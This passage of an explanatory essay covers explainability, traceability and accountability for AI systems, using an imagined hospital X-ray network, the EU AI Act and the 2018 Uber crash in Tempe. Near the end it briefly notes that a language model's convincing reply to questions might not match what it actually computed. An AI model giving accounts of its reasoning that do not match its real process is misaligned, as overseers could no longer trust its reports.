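| Plain gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| SmoothGrad, an averaged gradient | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

Across all rounds, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a method that covers parts of the image helped significantly with the huskies and wolves. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped with the leaves, and no method helped with the foxes. A standard measure of faithfulness, which deletes the highest-scoring pixels and records how far the output falls, did not predict which heatmaps would be useful.

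Colin and colleagues think this is because a heatmap shows where the important pixels are but not what about them matters. People can guess the rule if the bright area is snow, but if it is a fox's ear, they still don't know whether the network responds to its shape, colour or size. In Colin and colleagues' data, heatmaps helped less the more alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. This is only a correlation across a few tasks, but it makes sense, and it suggests that a heatmap might well help the hospital spot a network that reacts to the mark of a portable machine in the corner of the X-ray. A heatmap would be much less likely to expose a network that mistakes fluid from heart failure for pneumonia, because in both cases the bright area would be in the lungs.

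### Studies with doctors

The evidence for explanations is more favourable among doctors, who have expertise in the images they judge, than among laypeople. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found that explanations raised clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. Diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies and did not change significantly in four. However, some of those studies compared doctors who had an AI system and its explanations with doctors who had neither. In one such study, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5 to 88.5 percent, but the explanations may have contributed little to the gain.

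A fairer comparison gives everyone the AI but only some people the explanation. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports such an experiment, with radiologists looking for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on diseased and healthy patients, was 79.1 percent for radiologists with the AI alone and 83.8 percent for those who also had explanations. Both groups detected 90.4 percent of disease cases, so the benefit must have come from fewer false alarms.

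Other positive results are weaker than they look. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists improved from 96.7 to 99.9 percent on 912 CT images when they saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. But they had already read the same images without heatmaps, so a second look alone might have helped.

The greater worry is incorrect AI advice. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that such advice substantially worsens clinicians' decisions, and that clinicians often cannot tell it from correct advice. Explanations often raised trust in good systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, as they should, but occasionally they made people more willing to accept a wrong answer. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* cites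 a randomised study in which explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model. It also reports no known earlier test of whether explanations catch individual errors at a new hospital better than the model's own confidence does, a comparison the doctor on duty would need.

The kind of explanation also matters. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of software that judges how far a cancer has spread, radiologists could use highlighted image regions to check individual lesions but not the reasoning that led from lesions to a stage. They most trusted an explanation that matched their own clinical reasoning. Such a match makes an explanation plausible, but a wrong answer can also come with a plausible explanation.

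Hospitals can now also get reasons in words. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested diagnoses from a language model in a randomised experiment with 2,020 assessments by radiologists. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses. A list of alternative diagnoses, the format radiologists are used to, made them more likely to follow the model when it was wrong.

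## Traceability: records that link an output to its origins

The investigator at the imagined hospital wants to know where the score of 0.82 came from, which a heatmap cannot show. Software engineers have dealt with similar questions for decades. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) quotes the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, which defines traceability as the degree to which someone can establish a relationship between two or more things, especially if one came before the other. These things might be requirements, parts of a system or tests.

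In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission applied the idea to AI. According to the EU-funded project PANELFIT's restatement of the group's guidelines, developers should document the data, how it was gathered and labelled, the algorithms, and the system's decisions. The group expected such records to help explain why a decision was wrong. This is optimistic for a CNN, because records could show that the second update was running that night and that few of its training images came from patients with heart failure, but not what the network had learned from those images.

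Joshua Kroll argues in *Outlining Traceability* (2021) that records must cover how people created a system and for what purpose, as well as how it worked. Suppose the hospital had logged every X-ray, version and score, but nobody had written down whether the company built the network to diagnose patients or only to move urgent X-rays up the radiologist's list. The log would be incomplete by Kroll's standard. The purpose matters because confusing pneumonia with heart failure is a serious fault in a diagnostic tool but does little harm in a tool that only sorts a queue, since both conditions are urgent.

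### From a requirement to a line of code

*Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* (2026) gives the usual definition for ordinary software: engineers can follow a requirement forwards and backwards through its life. For example, the company might have trained its network only on adults and decided that the system must refuse X-rays of children. The chain could look like this:

1. Requirement: the system gives no score for patients under 18.
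2. Design: one component reads the date of birth from the image file, and another can block the score.
3. Low-level requirement: if the X-ray was taken before the patient's 18th birthday, show "not for use in children".
4. Code: a short function that compares the two dates.
5. Test: a file for a patient one day short of 18, which the system must refuse.

Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a typical traceability link as a simple comment, placed above a function, that gives the number of the requirement. They take the concept of a low-level requirement from DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, where it means a requirement precise enough for a programmer to write the code without further information.

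Gaps in such links can reveal problems, although the links do not prove that the code is right. Code that nobody can link to a requirement may be unnecessary or do something nobody wanted. A requirement without any code has probably been forgotten.

Even ordinary software often falls short of this ideal. Engineers usually keep the links in a table called a traceability matrix, but *ReqToCode* (2026) points out that the table gives no warning when a programmer deletes a function. The paper also cites a study of 55 practitioners, who widely saw traceability as costly manual work that frequent software changes tend to undo. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022) describes a company with thousands of developers and millions of lines of code where links from high-level requirements to code and tests were not readily available.

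### Where a network breaks the chain

Aravantinos and Diehl argue that nobody can derive low-level requirements from the requirement that the system recognise pneumonia. If engineers could break the task down that precisely, they could program it directly and would not need a network.

The software that runs a CNN is short and ordinary, and could just as well run a network that identifies dog breeds. The file of weights makes this network a pneumonia detector, but an engineer cannot label a weight of 0.3 as implementing requirement 12. Engineers therefore cannot inspect the file to find weights that correspond to no requirement, such as those that respond to portable X-ray machines, or to discover that the company forgot about heart failure.

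Research on curve detectors shows that the role of some individual neurons can be interpreted, although Aravantinos and Diehl wrote that this was impossible. But interpreting a neuron would not restore the traceability chain, because a curve detector helps the network recognize anything with a curved outline and so can't be traced to one particular requirement.

### Tracing data and decisions instead

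Aravantinos and Diehl propose substitutes for the missing links:

| Ordinary software | Trained network |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements | The same |
| Design and low-level requirements | Training images and labels, architecture, training settings |
| Source code | Code that runs the network, and the weights |
| Tests of single functions | None |
| Tests of the whole program | Validation and test images, some of which the network will get wrong |

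Linking every training image to the requirement "recognise pneumonia" would be useless, since every image would have the same link. The method therefore adds a document called a domain coverage model, which divides the requirement into the situations the system will meet. For chest X-rays, it might separate patients who stood from patients who lay in bed, and divide each group into those with pneumonia, heart failure, both or neither. Each image then belongs to one of eight cells. An empty cell for bedridden patients with heart failure would have shown the company the gap before the sale. The division is too coarse if most images fall into one cell, and too fine if many cells hold only a few.

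The architecture and training settings need a different kind of link, because engineers find them by trial and error. Aravantinos and Diehl suggest recording each version alongside the previous one, with both versions' scores on a fixed measure of quality. The series of improvements then justifies the final network. If the company changed its measure partway through, it would have to check the whole series again.

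They admit that a developer could cheat by handing over only the final version and calling it the first attempt. Rules against this, such as allowing only one new layer at a time, might make good designs impossible, because some networks improve only after several additions. The chain could also expose trade secrets. The proposal also assumes that the data set never changes, but the company may have retrained its network twice on new X-rays.

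SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety, rejected the paper, and Aravantinos and Diehl printed the three anonymous reviews at its end. One reviewer liked the pragmatism but called the restrictions "rather severe". Another praised the trial-and-error chain but objected that the coverage model gives no confidence that a trained network will meet its requirements. The third found the ideas immature, with about half a page on each, and said the paper lacked a concrete measure of quality.

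The second reviewer's objection is the most serious. A coverage model shows what the network had a chance to learn, but the network may have learned a shortcut instead. If nearly all the bedridden patients in the training data had pneumonia, filling the empty cell with twenty X-rays might not stop the network from relying on signs of the portable machine. Still, the coverage model would show the imbalance, so the engineer would know what to test.

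### What it takes to reconstruct one output

For the patient's X-ray, the investigator would need these records:

| Record | What it allows the investigator to check |
|---|---|
| The image as it reached the system | Whether it was the right patient's X-ray, undamaged |
| Preprocessing (cropping, resizing, brightness) | Whether part of a lung was cut off |
| The weights | Which of the three versions produced the score |
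| Versions of the software and hardware | Whether some other update changed the calculation |
| The score, the time and the alert threshold | What the doctor could have seen on the screen |
| Origins of the training data | Whose X-rays the company used and who labelled them |
| Sign-offs | Who approved the update, on what evidence and for which patients |

With the first five records, an engineer can quickly run the same image through the same network again and should get 0.82, apart from tiny rounding differences. The other two records cover how the network came to be there.

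A version number alone is weak evidence of which weights were running, because someone can replace a file without changing its label. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file itself, is safer because changing a single weight changes the code. Azarang describes a project whose release label was wrong for twelve releases in a row while every hash in the same record was correct. If the hospital can change the alert threshold in a settings menu, the threshold needs its own entry, because a hash of the weights would not cover it.

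Technical tools omit approvals more often than any other record, according to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). Engineers' tools log data sets and settings, but often not who approved a change or why. The approvals may be in email threads. In one of the paper's scenarios, a hospital uses an assistant to draft visit notes, and doctors then seem to overlook follow-up care. Investigators need to know which version was active, how often doctors accepted its drafts with few edits, and what approvals accompanied the decision to extend it to more patients. The paper proposes a single chronological log that holds both technical events and approvals and reveals any later tampering. Ojewale and colleagues designed the log for language models, but the same questions arise about an X-ray system.

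### Why repeating the training may not give the same weights

An investigator might also want to check that the company's weights came from the data it names, by training the network again and comparing the results. Aravantinos and Diehl say the recorded settings should be enough, together with the training data and architecture, to determine the trained network uniquely. These settings include the software and hardware versions and the random seeds, which are the starting numbers from which a computer generates its "random" choices.

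The seeds fix the initial weights, the order of the images and any random flips or crops. Rounding is harder to control. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the first sum rounds to 100,000,000, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of small units, and in some operations the order in which their results are added varies from run to run. Another model of processor may split the sum differently. According to PyTorch's documentation, results may differ between releases and platforms even with identical seeds.

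These differences are tiny at first, but they can grow because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen, in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), found that changing a single bit in the initial weights was enough to produce very different final weights.

Engineers can force a fixed order of operations, but Donglin Zhuang and colleagues, in *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2021), found that this can add up to 746 percent to running time. They also found that repeated runs barely differed in overall accuracy but differed much more on some parts of the data. So a rerun of the company's training could match the original on average and still perform differently on patients with heart failure. This is a reason to keep the weights themselves, since rerunning the recorded training procedure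 may not reproduce them.

### Estimating what one training image did

Even with perfect records of the 400,000 X-rays used to train a network, an investigator could not tell from those records which images raised a patient's score. Researchers use training-data attribution to try to estimate how an output would have changed if a particular image had been missing from the training set.

The direct way to measure how a training image affected an output is to remove the image, train the network again and compare the results. Doing this for each of VGG's training photographs, at two weeks per run, would take about 50,000 years.

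Influence functions, a tool from statistics, replace retraining with calculus. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). Let θ be the trained weights, n the number of training images, L(z, θ) the loss on training image z, and f(x, θ) the pneumonia score for the patient's X-ray x. If z had been missing, the score would have changed by about

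Δf ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(x, θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ).

From right to left, ∇L(z, θ) is the direction in weight space that would increase the loss on z, and the weights would be pushed in that direction if z were removed from the training data. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in every direction. Its inverse makes the weights move further in directions where the loss curves gently and less where it curves sharply. Finally, ∇f(x, θ) converts the movement of the weights into a change in the score.

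Suppose a model has a single weight θ and predicts the same length of hospital stay for everyone. Its training data are four stays of 1, 2, 3 and 6 days, and its loss on a stay of y days is ½(y − θ)². Training sets θ to the average, 3. To estimate the effect of removing the 6-day stay, the formula uses the gradient, 3 − 6 = −3, and the curvature, which is 1. It predicts a change of −3/4, to 2.25 days. The average of the other three stays is 2, so the predicted change has the right sign but is slightly too small. With a million patients, the error would be negligible.

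In a deep network, the first obstacle is the amount of computation required. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, or about 650 trillion entries for ResNet-50. Koh and Liang avoid constructing the full matrix by using methods that compute only its product with a given vector, but this is still slow for large networks.

The second obstacle is that the derivation assumes training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. A deep network's loss has no single lowest point, and engineers usually stop training before reaching any. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu et al., 2020) found the estimates fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Their quality also depended on the training settings and the test image. *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* (Bae et al., 2022) offered an explanation: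 in a deep network, the formula approximates a different quantity, closer to what would happen if training continued from the existing weights while staying near them. That quantity may still help to find mislabelled images, but it does not tell an investigator what a network that never saw the image would have done.

In 2025, Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom presented a method called MAGIC. It follows the effect of each training image through every step of the actual training run, with the random choices held fixed, instead of assuming that training reached a minimum of the loss. Its estimates came close to the results of real retraining, while estimates from earlier methods for large networks often correlated only weakly with those results. MAGIC has to go back through the whole training run for each output of interest, which is a lot of computing for every patient but could be reasonable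 for one disputed case. It also requires records that allow an exact replay, which few companies would keep unless they had planned to.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires some of these records for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 11, the provider, here the company, must draw up technical documentation before selling the system and keep it up to date. Annex IV requires this documentation to include the main design choices and the reasons for them, where the training data came from, how people labelled it, and signed and dated test reports. These requirements come fairly close to what Kroll asks for.

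Article 12, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its sale. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where the log must include the times of use and the people who verified a match. It does not explicitly require an X-ray system to log the image, the hash of the weights or the threshold. Technical standards could specify these details, but they are late. In the meantime, Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published a non-binding guide to record-keeping.

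Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the organisation that uses the system, here the hospital. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years. If the patient complained after a year, the investigator might therefore find a full description of the network but no log of the night in question.

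None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that Annex I covers. The International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices* explains that Annex I covers medical software that an outside body must assess. A system that helps diagnose pneumonia would normally need this assessment, so its date is August 2028.

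The amended law leaves several ways for the hospital's system to escape or lighten these duties:

- The rules reach a model already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the date. The company could go on selling an unchanged model without meeting Articles 11, 12 and 19. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may matter to public hospitals.
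- The European Commission may limit these duties where product law already gives equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases.
- Smaller companies may use a simplified form for their technical documentation.

Medical devices could also receive a larger exemption. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Commission proposal of December 2025 to move them to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly. The July 2026 regulation moved only machinery.

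A hospital could also comply with Article 12 and still lack the most useful record, which is how people worked with the system. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and versions omit this information. The hospital's log would contain "pneumonia, 0.82" and the time, but not whether the doctor had formed an opinion before seeing the output or had looked at the X-ray at all.

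### Record-keeping in practice

Many organisations already keep records voluntarily. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 87 said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system, and 47 said it kept some records by hand. The most common purpose, which 74 mentioned, was to monitor or improve the system's performance. Records kept for that purpose may not contain what an investigator needs.

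Sixteen participants reported faults in the records, such as missing details or contradictions between systems. More worryingly, 23 said that employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described colleagues who changed data in bulk to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit. Still, half of the participants said that record-keeping had changed their organisation for the better. The participants came from an online panel and many kinds of business, so the percentages may not hold for hospitals.

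The tools also have gaps. Azarang read the documentation of 47 software delivery platforms, 27 of them for AI models and agents. He found none that records, by default, a hash covering everything that determines an AI system's behaviour, including the model version, instructions and settings. Sixteen of the 27 AI platforms used a version number by default. The lack of such a hash matters most for AI agents, whose parts can change separately. A company that ships its CNN, preprocessing and settings as one fixed package can cover them all with a single hash.

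The social network X has published much of the code that selects posts for its users, about 615,000 lines. As outsiders, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) started from the finished list of posts and tried to trace each decision back to its source. In 13 places they could go no further because the release lacked a model, service, list or setting, and these gaps affected the parts that filter and rank posts. The release also contained old code that no longer had any effect, with 36 references to settings that could have misled a less careful reader. X may well have the missing pieces internally. An investigator at the hospital who received the company's code without its weights would have the same problem, because the missing file would be the one that determined the score.

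## Accountability: someone who must answer for the system

Good records can show the investigator what happened to the patient's X-ray, but they do not make anyone explain it. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022) argue in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* that requirements such as transparency and explainability achieve little unless somebody has to answer for failing to meet them.

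The definition of accountability given at the start comes from the study of government. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, wanted to assess whether the institutions of the European Union were accountable, but found the word too vague. Bovens therefore proposed a narrow definition whose parts an observer can check one by one: an actor, a forum, the actor's duty to explain and justify its conduct, questions and judgment from the forum, and possible consequences. The actor may be a person or an organisation, the forum may be informal, such as a journalist, and the duty need not be legal.

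If the company that sold the X-ray system posted a statement of regret on its website, this would not count as accountability, because the statement would address the public at large and nobody could question the company about it. It would also not be enough for the company's engineers to answer the hospital's questions as a courtesy, because they would have no duty to answer.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires possible consequences. Some think an actor need only report, justify and debate its conduct. Bovens argues that consequences must be possible, though not necessarily imposed, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. The consequences need not be punishments or come from the forum itself. In many countries, an ombudsman cannot punish anyone but can expose a failure that a parliament then acts on.

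### Who answers for the X-ray

In *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, Wieringa (2020) applied this definition to algorithms through a review of 242 articles. Wieringa argues that an algorithmic system needs a "networked" account, in which the people who decide on the system, those who develop it and those who use it each answer for their own part, to different forums and at different stages of the system's life.

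Suppose that a radiologist looked at the patient's X-ray the next morning and confirmed the reading of pneumonia. The network of accounts might then look like this:

| Actor | Forum | Conduct to justify | A question the forum might ask | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Medical device regulator | Selling the network for this use | How often does it mistake heart failure for pneumonia? | Fine or recall |
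| Hospital | Court, if the patient sues | Buying the system and letting staff rely on it at night | What training did the doctor on duty have? | Damages |
| Radiologist | Medical disciplinary tribunal | Confirming the reading | Did you check the size of the heart? | Warning or loss of licence |

Each forum applies its own standards, so the three could reach different verdicts about the events of the same night. The tribunal might find that the radiologist acted as a competent colleague would have, while the regulator finds the company's tests inadequate.

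It can be unclear who must answer for some decisions. Wieringa points out that no law sets a single acceptable level of error, and that specifications often do not say how to balance one kind of error against another. A lower alert threshold would catch more cases of pneumonia but also raise more false alarms. Choosing the threshold is an ethical decision, but a developer may treat it as a technical one. Wieringa reports the view that developers bear more responsibility the more such choices they withhold from users. The company would have to justify a threshold it had fixed, but it would share that duty with the hospital if the hospital could change the threshold.

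### Responsibility, liability and transparency

People often use "accountability" for three things that can exist without it.

Responsibility, in the moral sense, means deserving the blame or credit for an outcome. A hospital director who took office the day after the error may have to answer for it to the health ministry, even though they did nothing to cause it. But an engineer who left heart failure out of the company's tests to meet a deadline is to blame even if nobody ever asks about it.

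Liability is a duty to compensate. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes those who step forward to answer from those who step forward to pay. The company's insurer might pay the patient a settlement that bars both sides from discussing the case, which would meet the liability without anyone explaining what happened. A tribunal might question the radiologist and suspend their licence without giving the patient any money.

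Transparency makes information available, but the company could publish its code, weights and test results without anyone having to defend them. Wieringa contrasts passive transparency, "see for yourself how it works", with accountability, "let me tell you how it works, and why". Kemper and Kolkman (2018), in *Transparent to whom*, add that openness does not improve accountability without a critical audience. Few patients could critically assess a file of weights. Accountability can also exist without public transparency, as when a regulator questions a company in private.

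### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is responsible. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. The makers of a learning system cannot predict its behaviour well enough, because it comes from what the system has learned and not from rules they wrote.
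3. The system's users cannot predict or control it well enough either.
4. So when such a system does harm, there are cases in which nobody is responsible.

Matthias did not think it realistic to give up these machines, which means that society has to face the gap.

The claim about makers is too strong. The company could not have foreseen a score of 0.82 for this patient, but it could have measured how often its network mistakes heart failure for pneumonia. Its network also stays fixed between updates, whereas Matthias was concerned with machines that keep learning during use. Companies have known for years that error rates change when a network moves to a new hospital, as Zech and colleagues found, so they can foresee this risk and test for it at each hospital.

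Responsibility plausibly requires control, but that control can come before the harm. A drunk driver who cannot brake in time is still to blame because they chose to drive. Similarly, the company chose to sell the network and the hospital chose to use it. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, hold that delegating a task to a machine remains the person's own action, but they do not assign that person all the responsibility. In one of their examples, a personnel officer uses software to rank job applicants in cases it does not suit. The managers share the responsibility because the officer has had poor training and little time, and management encourages the practice.

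The doctor on duty, as the system's user, could have checked the size of the heart or ordered another test. How much blame they bear for not doing so depends on how busy the night was and what the hospital had taught them about the system.

These objections do not apply to every case. Suppose the company had tested thoroughly, the hospital had trained its staff, the doctor had checked the image, and the network had still failed on a very rare pattern. Perhaps nobody would deserve blame. But the same is true when a well-tested drug harms one patient in 100,000, so learning machines did not create the problem. The patient might also still have somebody to question. Cooper and colleagues note that a forum may call on an actor because of its money, its position or its ability to explain, even if that actor did not directly cause the harm. Matthias's argument therefore establishes at most a gap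 in blame, and whether there is also a gap in accountability depends on the rules people make.

### Four barriers

More often, somebody is at fault but does not come forward. Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), and later applied them to machine learning with Cooper and colleagues.

One barrier to accountability is that many people contribute to the software. Different people choose the task, label the X-rays, design the network, train it and pick the best version. They may also start from a general-purpose network that another company trained, which is also the work of many people. Cooper and colleagues think that tracing a harm through these contributions is difficult but possible. Bovens describes ways for a forum to avoid the search. It can hold the whole organisation to account, start with the person at the top,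 or pick any member to answer for the group, which is quick but usually unfair. Judging each person by their own contribution is fairer, and disciplinary tribunals treat doctors this way. But under this approach, a single doctor named on the chart may be easier to judge than a dispersed team of engineers.

Another barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as inevitable. This used to be a convenient excuse, but machine learning has made it more plausible, because every realistic classifier makes some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector that is 94 percent accurate. If it misdiagnoses 60 out of 1,000 patients, its developers can say that it works as promised, even though people decided that 94 percent was good enough.

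People also blame the computer, and then tend to stop looking for a human cause. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. With machine learning, a developer can blame the randomness of training or say that the error was within the promised rate. If the patient does not accept the second excuse, the developer can call the error a bug, and if that fails, go back to the promised rate.

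The last barrier is that software companies claim strong property rights over their products but disclaim responsibility for harm in their licence terms. They can also use trade secrecy to keep auditors out. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes a secret algorithm that the Houston school district used to rate teachers by their pupils' test results. The ratings affected pay and dismissals, but neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software produced them. The teachers won in court about a decade after the district introduced the algorithm.

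Cooper and colleagues recommend audits at every stage of development. They also favour strict liability, under which the party best placed to prevent a harm pays for it even if nobody proves fault. This would move the cost of such harms from the patient to the company and give the company a reason to be careful, but it would not by itself make anyone explain what went wrong.

### The crash in Tempe

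On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch over it. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs in its 2019 report:

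| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system labelled her a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser scanner, detected her: "other", not moving |
| 4.2 | "Vehicle", not moving |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | "Bicycle", not moving |
| 2.5 | "Bicycle", moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's path; planned to steer around her |
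| 1.2 | "Bicycle", fully in the car's path; began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Delay ended; sounded an alarm and began to slow down |

The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour and had more than 100 metres of road left when the system first detected Herzberg. But whenever the system changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore kept treating someone walking steadily across the road as a new object that was standing still or following a lane. The system never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

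Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent needless braking after false alarms. If full braking could no longer prevent a crash when the delay ended, the system was designed only to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, leaving any further action to the operator. Volvo's own emergency brake was switched off because it interfered with Uber's system (Poechhacker and Kacianka, 2021, *Algorithmic Accountability in Context*).

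Vasquez had been streaming a television programme on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The board gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks and supervising operators poorly, and for doing too little about the inattention that sets in when people monitor a machine that usually works. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one, and managers rarely checked the recordings of operators. The board also listed as factors that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired and that Arizona had supervised the tests too loosely.

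The board can make recommendations but cannot punish anyone. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Arizona suspended Uber's tests, and the company reached a private settlement with Herzberg's relatives.

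Short accounts of the crash can reproduce Nissenbaum's barriers. In *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024) write in passing that a malfunctioning algorithm did not detect the pedestrian. The log shows that the system did detect her, and their sentence mentions none of the people who designed, supervised or monitored the test.

### The moral crumple zone

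The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, but here the person protects the technology. Elish developed the idea before the Tempe crash, from cases such as Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected without warning and left the pilots to fly by hand.

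Tempe fits this description only in part. Poechhacker and Kacianka show that the operator's accountability depends on how one models the causes of the crash. In one of their three models, the operator can change the car's path directly. In another, the operator can do so only through the software. In the third, the operator cannot change it at all, so holding the operator accountable would make no sense. The evidence favours direct control. Vasquez disengaged the system by taking the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, and the board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

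Vasquez therefore had more control than Elish's definition implies. But Uber had created a job in which one person sat alone watching a machine that usually needed no help, and had done little to keep that person alert. Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. The case for calling this a moral crumple zone rests more on how little the people who designed the job had to answer for than on the blame Vasquez received.

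The doctor on duty at the imagined hospital could end up in the same position. The company's manual says that a doctor must check every result, so the company can present any error as the doctor's failure to check. Cooper and colleagues call this treating the human user as a scapegoat. A fair forum would ask what the doctor could have noticed with the time and training available, and then question the people who set those conditions.

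### Could the network answer for itself?

If an AI system could be the accountable actor, nobody would need to find a person to hold accountable. Nguyen, Lins and colleagues (2024) report in *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* that this possibility is debated, partly because such systems lack self-awareness. Kun sometimes writes as if the AI were the actor, complaining that people often cannot question today's AI, discuss anything with it or punish it. But in Kun's working definition, the forum questions a "responsible party" about the AI.

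In Kun's example of accountability done well, a company also answers for its software. In 2020 outside researchers audited pymetrics, a firm whose software screened job applicants, to see whether it kept its promises about fairness. The firm's staff supplied information and helped with the code, and the firm had 30 days to fix any problems before the auditors published them.

The hospital's network would fail most of Bovens's conditions. It cannot justify its conduct, and a heatmap from a separate method does not justify it either. A language model could at least reply to a forum's questions, although a convincing reply might not match what the model had computed. Consequences are a harder problem because the network has nothing to lose. Engineers can retrain it or switch it off, and Kun considers such updates important because the purpose of accountability is to improve future behaviour.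 But the threat of retraining cannot make the network more careful in advance, as the threat of a fine can with a company.

Companies are not conscious either, but courts can hold them to account because they own money and the people who run them will change what they do to keep it. A law could give an AI system its own fund to compensate victims, but that would create liability without accountability. A manufacturer might also put very little into the fund and use it to protect its other assets. An AI agent that planned ahead and changed its behaviour to avoid penalties would be a better candidate for accountability than a CNN, which only turns an X-ray into two scores.

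## Whether meeting one demand meets another

Meeting one of the four demands does not guarantee meeting the others, though people often assume that an understandable model will also give patients their reasons, or that good records will make somebody answer for a mistake. One counterexample is enough to refute each assumption, and variations on the imagined hospital's system provide them.

| Case | What it has | What it lacks | Claim it refutes |
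|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital ranks patients by a simple points rule but keeps the rule secret | Interpretability | Explainability for the patient | An understandable model gives people reasons |
| The company logs everything about a network nobody understands | Traceability | Interpretability | Complete records make a model understandable |
| The screen shows a convincing heatmap that is unfaithful | A plausible explanation | The real reasons | People who find an explanation convincing know why the network gave its answer |
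| The company has complete logs but no duty to show them to anyone | Traceability | Accountability | Good records make somebody answer |
| The company must pay for harm even without fault and defend its testing to a regulator, but cannot explain single scores | Accountability | Explainability | Nobody can answer for a system without explaining each output |

The secret rule might give two points for a fever, three for low oxygen and one for being over 65, and send anyone with four or more to the front of the queue. A nurse could apply it in seconds. An interpretable model like this makes it easy for the hospital to explain a patient's place in the queue, but that doesn't help the patient if the hospital refuses to explain it.

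A faithful explanation does not necessarily make a network interpretable. If painting out the portable machine's mark lowered the patient's score from 0.82 to 0.35, the patient would have a sound explanation for the score, but the network as a whole would be no easier to understand.

The last case includes a regulator because liability alone is not accountability. It is still the most controversial of the five, because many people would say the company has not accounted for the patient's treatment if it cannot explain the 0.82.

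### The argument for explaining every decision

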